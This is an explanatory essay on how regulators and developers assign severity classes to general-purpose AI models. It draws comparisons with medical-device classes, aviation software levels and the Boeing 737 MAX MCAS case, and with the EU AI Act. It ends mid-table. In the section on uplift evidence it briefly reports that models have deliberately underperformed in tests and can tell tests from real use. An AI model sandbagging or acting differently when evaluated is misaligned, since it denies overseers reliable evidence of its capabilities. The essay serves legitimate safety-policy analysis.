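# Assigning severity classes to hazards from general-purpose AI systems

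## What a severity class is for, and why general-purpose models strain it

A severity class is a category that a regulator, standards body or developer assigns to a system according to how bad the harm from it could be. The class determines which safeguards the maker must build in and how strong the evidence of safety must be (the evidentiary bar) before anyone may build, release or go on using the system. Classes exist because good evidence takes time and money to produce, and a regulator that required the same amount for every product would require too much for harmless ones or too little for deadly ones.

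The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, sorts medical devices into Class I for low risk, Class II for medium and Class III for high. It generally asks for more evidence for Class III devices than for those in the other two classes, as the Pew Charitable Trusts explained in *Facilitating Medical Device Innovation* (2012). AI developers and governments now sort general-purpose models in a similar way. A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into products its developer did not choose.

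A hazard is a condition or capability that could lead to harm, such as a worn seal in a pump or a model's ability to help an attacker. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, likelihood is how probable it is, and risk combines the two. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires analysts to assess severity and likelihood separately, and to settle severity first, in its safety manual for air traffic services, the *ATO SMS Manual* (2026). Its severity scale has five levels, from "minimal" to "catastrophic", which means an accident with at least one death. The FAA also warns that a milder effect may happen so much more often than the worst one that it carries the greater risk. A severity class therefore omits likelihood, which a risk estimate would include. This omission is practical because people can often agree on how bad an outcome would be long before they can agree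 on how likely it is.

### A device whose failures fit in a table

An infusion pump pushes fluid into a patient at a set rate. It can deliver too much or too little, or stop. Air can get into the line, or something can block it, and the FDA's *Assurance Case Report (guidance section 6)* mentions both among the faults a pump may detect and signal with an alarm. The list of possible faults is long but finite. For *A hazard analysis for a generic insulin infusion pump* (2010), FDA researchers consulted manufacturers, pump users and clinicians, read standards and accident reports, and put what they found into tables.

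Later experience suggests that such tables can cover a great deal. In *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019) analyzed 70 pump recalls from 2001 to 2017, all in Class I, the FDA's most serious recall category. (Device classes run the other way, with Class I the lowest risk.) They sorted the hazards into three types, according to whether energy, information or both caused the harm, and the direct causes into five, one of which was "unknown". Inaccurate dosing was an important source of risk, and component failure was the main direct cause.

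Once the failures are listed, assigning the class is almost mechanical. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has three classes. In the simplified wording of the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, class A means no injury is possible, class B means no serious injury is possible, and class C means death or serious injury is possible. Pump software that could deliver a fatal dose therefore belongs in class C. The class determines how much the maker must document and test. For example, only class C requires a detailed design document. A program with several parts takes the class of its highest-class part.

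The standard of evidence for infusion pumps is also fairly concrete. In *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the FDA asks makers for a safety case, which RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, described as a claim about the device, an argument for the claim, and evidence for the argument.

### The maximum-severity argument

Suppose a regulator classes AI models the way IEC 62304 classes software, by the worst that could come of them. Write U(m) for the set of all uses of a model m, and s(u) for the severity of the harm that could follow from a use u. The class is then

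C(m) = max s(u), over all uses u in U(m).

For the pump, U(m) is short enough that somebody can check every entry, but for a general-purpose model it has no end. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-ended domains" for environments where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system.

Because C(m) is a maximum, adding a use to the list can raise it but never lower it. A single use of top severity puts a model in the top class, however many harmless uses it has. Nearly any model that handles language well has at least one such use, because the worst crimes and accidents include ordinary steps. A poisoner may need a supplier's catalogue translated, and a group planning an attack has to write messages and keep to a timetable. Almost every capable model therefore falls in the top class, and the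 scale no longer distinguishes between them.

The argument that caution requires putting every general-purpose model in the top class uses no fact about how dangerous a particular model is, and it would apply equally well to a dictionary or a telephone. A regulator who accepts it has two bad options: hold a phrasebook app to the standard meant for a model that can help design a pathogen, or lower that standard until the phrasebook app can meet it.

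The usual repair is to count only the uses that the model makes noticeably more probable. Let p(u | m) be the probability that someone carries out the harmful use u over some fixed period when the model is available, and p(u | no m) the probability when people have only the tools they had before. Choose a minimum increase δ. Then

C_δ(m) = max s(u), over uses u with p(u | m) − p(u | no m) ≥ δ.

A model's uplift is what it adds to what a person could already do. The worst plausible misuse is the most harmful use that remains after excluding those with little or no uplift. Translating a catalogue for a poisoner is excluded because free translation tools already exist, so the model adds almost nothing. Expert help with a step that used to defeat amateurs still counts.

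The filtered formula restores a working scale, but whoever sets its terms has a lot of discretion. To illustrate how much with invented numbers, suppose δ is 1 in 1,000.

- A model raises the probability of an attack that would kill a million people by 1 in 10,000. The filter drops that use, although the expected toll is 100 deaths. It keeps a use that adds 1 in 100 to the probability of a single death, where the expected toll is a hundredth of a death. A smaller δ for graver harms would help, and so would classing by expected harm outright.
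- An attacker could poison the water of any one of 1,000 towns, and the model adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability for each. Entered as 1,000 separate uses, none of them passes. Entered as the single use "poison a town's water", the increase is about 1 in 100 and it passes easily. The class turns on how finely the analyst cuts up the uses.
- Ten models come out in a row, each adding 9 in 10,000 to what the one before it made possible. None passes when the comparison is with its predecessor. Together they have added almost 1 in 100.

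Marginal risk is the most awkward of these in practice. Bengio and colleagues define it as what a model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies, so the baseline rises with every release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to judge increases in risk against "appropriate base cases". That is sensible, but people can still disagree about which base case is appropriate.

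### Four filters and what people dispute about them

Regulators and developers narrow the list of uses by plausibility, setting and safeguards, as well as by uplift.

A plausibility test sets a minimum for p(u | m) and excludes anything below it. Air traffic analysts have a workable version. The FAA counts an effect as credible if it is reasonable to expect it under the conditions being studied and within the life of a typical air traffic control system, which it takes to be 30 years. It tells analysts to look up what happened after similar changes, use statistics where they exist, and ask how many defences would have to fail at once. New AI models have no comparable record, so deciding what is plausible depends more on judgment. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI tracked a category of capability only if it saw a plausible way for that capability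 to cause severe harm, and gave minimal detail on how it arrived at severity or probability. Without that detail, outsiders can't easily tell whether a category was excluded for good reason or for convenience.

The evidence for uplift comes mostly from tests before release, which have their own weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that models have deliberately underperformed in experiments, and that some can now tell a test from real use. Uplift also depends on who uses the model, since the same model may help a novice a great deal and a trained virologist not at all.

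An assessor can shorten U(m) by considering only the setting where the system will work. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions classify each use case by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and how far an error can be undone. For AI agents, which act on other software instead of only answering questions, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has a rubric of twelve dimensions, each with three tiers. An agent scores low on autonomy if a person must take part in every action and high if nobody oversees it in real time. It scores low on reach if it touches one internal system and high if it touches other organisations' systems. These methods suit an organisation that controls its own deployment. A model's developer often does not know the settings in which it will be used, and a customer can change them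 soon after the assessment.

Safeguards, finally, lower p(u | m), but people disagree about how much credit to give them. The FAA allows analysts to count a control only if it is already part of the operating airspace and has proved effective. Safeguards on AI models are harder to credit because some can be removed. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Anyone can download that model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The same training might deserve real credit in a model that stays on its developer's servers.

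### Three bases for a class

Even with a filter in place, an assessor has to decide what to look at when assigning a severity class. Schemes for AI mostly use one of three bases, or a mixture of them.

Capability is what the model can do. The assessor tests it and compares the results with a capability threshold, a description of the level of ability that moves a model into a higher class. This evidence is fairly direct and available before release, but Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because a capability causes harm only when someone has the access and the motive to use it.

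Deployment context is where the system works, what it can access or affect, and who depends on it. The evidence for it comes from contracts, access permissions and instructions for use. A related concept is intended purpose, the use that a provider states in its instructions, marketing and documentation. Intended purpose is easy to establish, but a provider can easily word it to suit the class it wants. Toh and Jain propose that a stated purpose may raise a system's class but may never lower it below the one its capability calls for.

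Classifying by worst plausible misuse means working out who might want to do harm, what they lack, and whether the model supplies it. This approach comes closest to what people fear, and it depends most on expert judgement.

Developers were still basing their safety frameworks on different things when Bengio and colleagues compared them in February 2026. Magic, which builds coding models, set numerical thresholds on capability benchmarks. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, rated the likelihood and severity of harm in context. Amazon defined its thresholds as capabilities that could cause significant harm to the public if misused, which does not separate capability from misuse.

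### Before and after safeguards

An assessor assigns an inherent class before crediting any safeguards and a residual class after crediting them. This difference explains why the FDA puts infusion pumps in Class II even though they can kill a patient. Apart from devices of a new type, the FDA reserves Class III for devices whose risks its general and special controls cannot adequately contain, and it judges that performance standards contain the pump's risks.

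Under IEC 62304, a maker may lower the class of its software on the basis of protection outside the software, such as a motor that physically cannot turn fast enough to do harm. Having one part of the program watch another does not lower the class, however useful it may be. Much of the protection on a chatbot would probably not lower its class under such a rule, because it consists of further training of the model or other software that reads the model's answers.

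A scheme needs to specify what the inherent and residual classes are each used for. If the class determines which safeguards a developer must have, it should be the inherent class. Otherwise a developer could install strong safeguards, move to a lower class because of them, and then no longer be required to have them. The residual class is useful later, for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release. Bengio and colleagues found that AI developers' frameworks commonly include both a test of capabilities before mitigation and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards.

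### When the evidence does not settle the class

Every scheme has a default rule, stated or not, for a system whose class remains in doubt. IEC 62304 explicitly assigns class C to software that the maker has not classified. The FDA's rule is harsher, because by law a device of a new type goes automatically into Class III, whatever its actual risk, if there is nothing on the market to compare it with. The maker can then file a De Novo request arguing for Class I or II, and under *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021) the FDA has 120 days to decide. If it declines, the device stays in Class III, and the maker may not sell it without finding another legal route.

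Assigning new products to the highest class by default puts the burden of proof on the maker, who knows the product best. It also makes the maker of a harmless new product pay for unnecessary evidence. Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 for that reason, but until 2012 a maker had to apply by the ordinary route and fail before using it. That expense matters for AI because nearly every leading model is, in the relevant sense, a new type of device.

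Several AI companies have in effect defaulted upward for particular hazards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 these companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. Toh and Jain suggest a milder version, in which a system not yet shown to be safe may be placed one tier higher until the developer supplies the evidence.

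The opposite default leaves a model in the lower class until somebody proves that it belongs higher. This spares developers needless expense, but it also rewards them for not looking very hard for hazards. Banks face the same temptation when they rate their own loans. A weak search finds few risks, and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, finding none does not mean that the risks are low. The likely result is underclassification, in which a system is placed in a lower class than its hazards warrant, by mistake or on purpose.

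### Three hypothetical systems

The table below classes three invented systems on each basis, before safeguards, on a scale of Low, Medium and High.

| System (hypothetical) | Capability | Deployment context | Worst plausible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model: small and specialised; a hospital uses it for medication instructions | Low: it can only translate | High: a mistranslated dose could kill a patient | Low: free tools already translate for criminals |
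| Consumer chatbot: a large model open to the public, with no access to other software | High: tests could not rule out real help to a novice making a biological weapon | Medium: people may act on bad advice about their health | High: an attack with mass casualties |
| Autonomous coding agent: a mid-sized model that changes a payment company's live servers without approval | Medium: it can exploit known software flaws but finds few new ones | High: one error could stop payments for millions of people | Low: only the company's engineers can use it, and they could do the damage by hand |

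The ranking of the three systems depends on whether they are judged by capability or by context. The translation model is the least worrying by capability but ranks above the chatbot by context. Neither ranking is wrong. Testing the model's abilities would never reveal the danger of a wrong dose, and inspecting the hospital would reveal little about biological weapons.

Toh and Jain assign their tiers by taking the highest class on any basis, which may appeal to an assessor who wants to miss nothing. Here that method makes all three systems High, so the problem of the maximum recurs, this time across bases. It is not quite as bad as before, because the inputs are now facts about particular systems. If the same translation model were used in a phrasebook app for tourists, its context class would fall to Low, and so would its overall class.

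Safeguards also affect the three columns differently. If the chatbot's developer adds a filter that reliably blocks questions about weapons, the residual class for misuse might fall to Medium, but the capability remains for anyone who gets hold of the weights. The payment company could lower the coding agent's context class by having an engineer approve each change, without retraining the model.

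### One class for each hazard, or one for the whole system

So far each system has had a single class on each basis. An assessor can instead class each hazard separately, without combining the results. A model might then be High for biological weapons, Medium for cyberattacks and Low for manipulation. OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues described it, had separate categories for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement capabilities.

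A single class for the whole system is normally the highest of its classes for individual hazards, so it loses information. A model that is High on biology and Low on five other hazards gets the same label as a model that is High on all six. With separate classes, the first model's developer can focus on screening biology questions without restricting ordinary programming. The default rule also becomes less burdensome, because an inconclusive biology test raises only the biology class.

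The hazards may not be separate. IEC 62304 lets parts of a program have different classes only if the maker can show that they are independent, and running them on different hardware is a particularly strong argument. Neural networks offer no comparable separation. Bengio and colleagues note that these models spread information across billions of parameters, which makes it hard to tie a behaviour to any one part, and Raman and colleagues advise evaluators to look at how capabilities interact. A model with middling skill in biology and strong skill at running long projects unaided may be more dangerous than either class suggests. Some safeguards also have to cover all hazards together. A thief who copies the weights gets every capability, so security against theft has to match the highest class assigned to any hazard.

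## Aircraft software and the Boeing 737 MAX: class by effect of failure

In civil aviation, engineers class each hazard separately instead of giving the whole aircraft one class. They list what each system is supposed to do, identify how it could stop working or work wrongly in each phase of flight, and class each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. They call each of these failures a failure condition, and the process a functional hazard assessment.

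The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions into five classes by their effects. A failure condition with no safety effect may inconvenience passengers, and a minor one slightly increases the crew's work. A major one significantly reduces safety margins or burdens the crew, and may injure passengers. A hazardous one may overload the crew so much that they can't do their jobs accurately, or may seriously injure or kill a few people other than the crew. A catastrophic one kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

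Each class has a probability target, and a matching software level under DO-178C, a standard from the aviation standards organisation RTCA.

| Class | Highest average probability per flight hour | DO-178C level | Objectives | Of these, needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | About 1 in 1,000,000,000, and never from a single failure | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | About 1 in 10,000,000 | B | 69 | 18 |
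| Major | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | About 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The strictest target goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave all system failures together a budget of 1 in 10 million. Checking the combined total for every aircraft was impractical, so the regulators assumed that no design had more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

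10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA still uses the figure because aircraft built to it have proved acceptably safe, but warns that meeting it isn't enough. A manufacturer must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic.

Probability targets suit parts that break at random. Software doesn't wear out, and a flaw in it produces the same wrong result whenever it receives the same inputs. The FAA acknowledges that no one can test every state of a highly integrated system. It therefore accepts evidence of how carefully the developer worked, and asks for more care where a failure would be worse.

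The DO-178C objectives specify that care. At Level C, for example, tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own. The number of objectives more than doubles from Level D to Level C, then rises by only nine from Level C to Level A. Most of the extra rigour at the top comes from independence, meaning that someone other than the author checks the work.

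### How Boeing classed MCAS

The 737 MAX is a version of the Boeing 737 with larger engines. During its design, Boeing found that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing addressed this partly by adding the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

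MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one could activate MCAS. If the pilot brought the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS activated again five seconds later.

False sensor readings activated the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of takeoff. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff.

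Boeing had considered this hazard in its safety analysis, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed for its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The NTSB had taken part in both investigations. Boeing classed uncommanded MCAS activation, up to the full movement that MCAS could produce, as major in the normal flight envelope (the range of conditions in ordinary flying).

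The class rested on what pilots would do. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions, among others:

- Crews would readily recognise an uncommanded input and could counter it by moving the controls in the ordinary way, without a special procedure.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot would act at once to remove the extra force on the controls, for instance by re-trimming, which means resetting the stabilizer.
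- The crew would follow the procedures they had memorised in training.

Boeing expected that if the stabilizer kept moving, the crew would recognise a "runaway stabilizer" and follow the existing procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim. On these assumptions, an unwanted activation would burden the crew, which is roughly what "major" means.

The design allowed pilots about four seconds to recognise a malfunction and react. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, traced the figure to FAA guidance for test flights, which often allowed one second for recognition and three for reaction. Manufacturers seemed to have adopted the sum as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabilizer would move just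 over one degree, which a pilot could easily overcome.

The JATR found no studies that supported the guidance. It cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Airline pilots on an ordinary flight expect no fault, unlike test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do about it. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if that time was under one second. The default rule for the most important piece of evidence therefore favoured the lower class.

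### What the simulator left out

Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator. The simulator moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, and pilots assessed the result. They could see the trim wheel turning, feel the control column grow heavier and watch the nose drop.

A real sensor failure would have done more than move the stabilizer. On both accident flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and the left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The simulator tests included none of these effects. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to evaluate the response to the stabilizer's movement, whatever the cause.

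Three crews are known to have faced the full set of symptoms. The first, who flew the Lion Air aircraft on the trip before the crash, countered several MCAS inputs, noticed the pattern, cut off the electric trim and landed safely. The crew of flight 610 countered more than 20 inputs over six minutes before they lost control. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. Shortly before impact the electric trim seems to have been on again, and MCAS made one more input.

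The assumed response was possible, but none of the crews carried out the runaway procedure at the first input. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said in an agency announcement that there was a gap between the assumptions and what the crews experienced, and that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

The assumption that crews would recover had to hold almost every time. Let r be the rate of unwanted activations per flight hour and q the share of crews who fail to recover, so that fatal accidents happen at a rate of r × q. The major class allows r to be at most 1 in 100,000. At that rate, r × q stays within the catastrophic target of 1 in a billion only if q is at most 1 in 10,000. Two of the three crews failed to recover. That sample is tiny, and it is biased because investigators look hardest at crashes, but the failure rate in it is far above 1 in 10,000.

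Manufacturers do not estimate q, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. If the crew can recognise the problem and the required actions are not too burdensome, an analyst may assume the crew will take them. In effect, the analyst treats q as either zero or too high to accept, depending on a judgment about workload.

### When MCAS gained more power

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016 it decided to extend the function to low speeds, to improve how the aircraft behaved near a stall. The stabilizer has less effect at low speeds, so it had to move further, and the limit for one activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5. The first automatic inputs on the accident flights lasted nine or ten seconds, which at 0.27 degrees per second is roughly the full new limit.

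According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator after the change, and Boeing concluded that the class was still correct. But the JATR found that Boeing had not updated the system safety assessment, the formal analysis of what could go wrong and how. That assessment covered Revision C of the requirements for the MCAS software, which had only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

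These accounts are compatible. Pilots reassessed how hard the movement was to handle, but the formal analysis of its causes did not change. Boeing said that high speed was the critical case, so adding low speeds did not require a new assessment. It also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim each time. This reasoning applied the earlier assumption about pilots to a function that was now stronger.

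Another analysis might have caught the problem. Boeing had a company-wide method for studying how single and multiple failures spread through an aircraft, but for the angle-of-attack sensors it examined only the worst combination, in which one sensor was lost and the other gave a false reading. The result was already classed as catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. This was a different form of the maximum-severity problem, because a new hazard could not raise a class that was already at the top. Boeing did not separately analyze the failure of one sensor, which looked less severe but was much more likely.

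### What the class allowed

Because the hazard was classed as major, Boeing had to show only that the systems behind MCAS met the requirements for major hazards. The ban on single failures applies to catastrophic conditions, so the major class did not require a second sensor. The JATR noted that MCAS had no sensor voting, in which a computer compares several readings and rejects the odd one. It also lacked limits on its authority that would have kept the effects of a failure consistent with the major class.

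A higher class would not necessarily have changed this. The safety assessment also included an MCAS failure condition classed as hazardous, with a target of 1 in 10 million per flight hour. To meet the target, the assessment multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope. This allowed the system to fail once in 10,000 flight hours and still meet the target. The JATR considered the 1-in-1,000 figure to be meant for choosing flight tests, and said that using it this way was not standard practice. Only the catastrophic class would have ruled out dependence on one sensor regardless of the calculated probability of failure.

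Software assurance would not have helped much either. When MCAS received a false reading, it did what its designers had specified. The DO-178C objectives are mainly about whether a program meets its requirements, and here the requirements were at fault.

The major class was a residual class, because Boeing had already counted the pilots as a safeguard. But it then served as an inherent class, determining which safeguards the aircraft needed. This reasoning was circular, because confidence in the pilots lowered the class, and the lower class removed the pressure to add a second sensor reading or clearer warnings, which would have made the pilots' job easier.

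Boeing's defence is that it followed the rules. It told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB agreed that these assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. This is a fair defence of the assumptions, but it does less to explain the missing alerts or the outdated safety assessment. The JATR also found that relying on pilots before trying to remove the hazard through design went against Boeing's own instructions for safe design. After the JATR reported, Boeing said it would work with the FAA on the recommendations (Polek, 2019, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*).

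In response to the same defence, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that if an aircraft that complied with the regulations could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself was flawed.

### Who checked the class

US law lets the FAA delegate parts of certification to a manufacturer's staff, who make decisions on the agency's behalf. Many countries do something similar, since regulators rarely have enough specialists. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, and they covered five aircraft programmes.

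The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing. Boeing submitted a summary of the functional hazard assessment too late for the FAA to influence the design, and left important assumptions in internal documents. Descriptions of MCAS were spread over several files. The JATR concluded that the FAA could not independently judge whether Boeing's proposed certification work on MCAS was adequate, and believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

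The pilots had even less information. Boeing removed MCAS from the draft crew operating manual in early 2016, around the time it extended the function to low speeds. As a result, FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not fully understand the system either.

The lower class let Boeing do less analysis, keep the existing sensor arrangement and present the MAX as close to the previous 737. The JATR found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and the House committee listed production pressure among the causes of the flawed design. Neither finding shows that anyone chose "major" to save money. An honest mistake about pilots' reactions would have produced the same class, and the delegated system was poorly suited to detecting either a mistake or a deliberate choice.

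The FAA's later remedies addressed the aircraft's design. Its review of the aircraft (FAA, 2022) lists the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue, followed by the repeated MCAS commands and how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* describes the required changes, which include software to prevent erroneous activation and an alert when the two sensors disagree. Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers that rely on a crew's response should check that the crew will recognise the warning, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or does nothing.

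### Which parts of the method need a bounded function

MCAS had a single function, and engineers could describe when it operated and what it moved. Boeing was therefore able to list the hazard, and did, but recorded the wrong severity for it. In the notation of the maximum-severity argument, a bounded function lets an assessor write out U(m), but the assessor still has to estimate s(u) for each entry. That estimate can depend on the behaviour of people outside the system, which is much harder to list.

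The numerical targets only work for a system with a bounded function. One in a billion per flight hour is a safe limit for each catastrophic failure condition only if there are few of them. With 10,000 such conditions, each exactly at that limit, the total would be 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, ten times the rate of severe accidents from all causes that the British regulators started with. Nobody can count the catastrophic failure conditions of a general-purpose model, so nobody can divide a risk budget among them. Such a model also has no obvious equivalent of a flight hour, since one hour of use might mean correcting a school essay or operating a company's servers.

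Most of DO-178C has the same limitation. Developers who follow it trace code to written requirements and test against them, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no written requirements for most of what the model can do. The principle that worse failures demand more careful work is easy to apply to these models, but the 71 objectives are not.

The method does not cover deliberate misuse. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that this analysis considers, and attacks aimed at the weakest point are not random failures with an average rate. Aviation's probability targets therefore offer little guidance on several of the gravest AI hazards, such as help with biological weapons.

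Other parts of the method work without a complete list. An assessor can define severity classes by effects on people, whatever the system does. The single-failure rule also applies, because the assessor assumes that a safeguard has failed and checks what protection remains. A developer could switch off a chatbot's filter for weapons questions and test whether anything else prevents a catastrophic answer. The test would show whether the filter was the only effective safeguard, but not how often filters fail.

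Testing the human response also applies to AI systems, perhaps more directly than anything else. In the earlier hypothetical, a payment company lowered the context class of its coding agent by having an engineer approve each change. That engineer is in much the same position as the MAX pilot. Before crediting the approval, an assessor would want to see engineers review harmful changes on a busy day, among routine requests and false alarms, without knowing they were being tested. The assessor would also need to repeat the test when the agent gained access to more systems, because a response adequate for the old version may be too slow for the new one.

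Aviation has a precedent for hazards whose circumstances nobody can list. The FAA exempts certain failures of escape slides and emergency lighting from the usual probability analysis because evacuations vary too much for anyone to define suitable scenarios. Instead, it requires particular design features or demonstrated reliability.

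## The EU AI Act: class by intended purpose, with a compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes most AI systems by the purpose their providers state, whereas aviation engineers class a failure by how it would affect the people aboard. A provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. General-purpose models have no single stated purpose, so the Act has separate rules for them, which start from the amount of computation used in training.

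*Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes four levels for AI systems. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For most chatbots and image generators, the only duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and there are almost no duties for spam filters.

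A provider classifies its system mainly by checking whether the system's intended purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It doesn't have to estimate the probability or severity of harm, because legislators made that judgement once, when they wrote the list.

### Products and listed uses

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because it has a listed use (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 6*).

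The product route covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess that product before sale. Annex I lists the relevant laws, which cover products including medical devices, lifts and toys. Software that sets the dose in an infusion pump would be a typical example.

A component can count as a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. This failure test is similar to the aviation method. The Commission notes that providers have less control over its result than over the result of a purpose test.

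The other route is through Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area count. For example, the list includes software that scores a person's creditworthiness but not software that scores only companies, even if the two work in the same way. The Act considers the setting only as far as the intended purpose includes it, whereas China's grading principles use the setting directly.

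Many of the listed uses involve decisions about individuals, such as whom to hire or admit to a country. Helping an attacker make a biological weapon is not listed, and it would fit badly in a scheme based on intended purpose, because no provider markets a model for that.

Human review does not lower a system's class. The European Commission reasons that having a person check the output does not change what the system is for, and that the high-risk class itself requires human oversight. Hiring software is still high-risk if recruiters check every ranking it produces. The class is therefore close to an inherent one, unlike the class Boeing gave MCAS.

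### Why GPT-3 did not fit the 2021 proposal

Intended purpose comes from product safety law, where it works well. A lift carries people between floors, and its maker can test it for that. Boine and Rolnick (2023) argue in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that the Commission applied the idea to AI because officials had in mind statistical software with a single job. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that predicted whether US defendants would reoffend. It was mainly a regression on facts such as age and number of earlier arrests. A regulator who knows the purpose of a program like that knows most of what matters about who it could hurt.

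In June 2020, ten months before the Commission published its proposal, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could summarise, translate and answer questions. It could also draft a job advertisement or rank the applicants. A regulator who looked only at the model's stated purpose would not have found it on the list of high-risk uses. Counting everything the model could do would have put it and every similar model in the high-risk class, which is the maximum-severity problem in a legal setting.

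The French presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU law, had drafted rules for general-purpose systems by June 2022. Boine and Rolnick say that policymakers noticed the gap later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

### OpenAI and the Council on excluded uses

The French text would have exempted a provider that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". The Council kept both the exemption and the exception in the position it adopted that December.

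In a 2022 white paper for EU officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use its capabilities for high-risk purposes. OpenAI pointed out that customers reached GPT-3 through its servers, so it could review who signed up and what they built. The company would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might support using it to draft job advertisements that a person reviewed before publication.

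This was a reasonable account of purpose, but it depended on OpenAI being able to see and stop what its customers did. A developer can no longer do that once it publishes a model's weights.

OpenAI also objected to the rule about misuse. A provider that investigated misuse would acquire "sufficient reasons" to expect it and lose the exemption, while a provider that never looked would keep it. The objection is sound, although OpenAI had an obvious interest in its systems being placed in the lower class. It proposed exempting providers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it. This would have encouraged providers to look for misuse, but it set no limit on how much could remain after those measures.

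In April 2022, a report for European Parliament committees proposed adding systems whose text could pass for a human's to Annex III. OpenAI warned that this could make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E inherently high-risk, and suggested relying on transparency duties instead. The final Act does this for generated content.

The final Act also dropped the Council's rule on excluded uses, went back to classifying systems by intended purpose, and added a chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI largely got what it wanted on the point that mattered most to it, since a system is not high-risk just because it can serve a high-risk use. The 2026 draft guidelines have reopened that question.

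| Text | What keeps a general-purpose system out of the high-risk class | What puts it back in |
|---|---|---|
| French presidency, June 2022 | The provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses | The provider has good reason to expect misuse |
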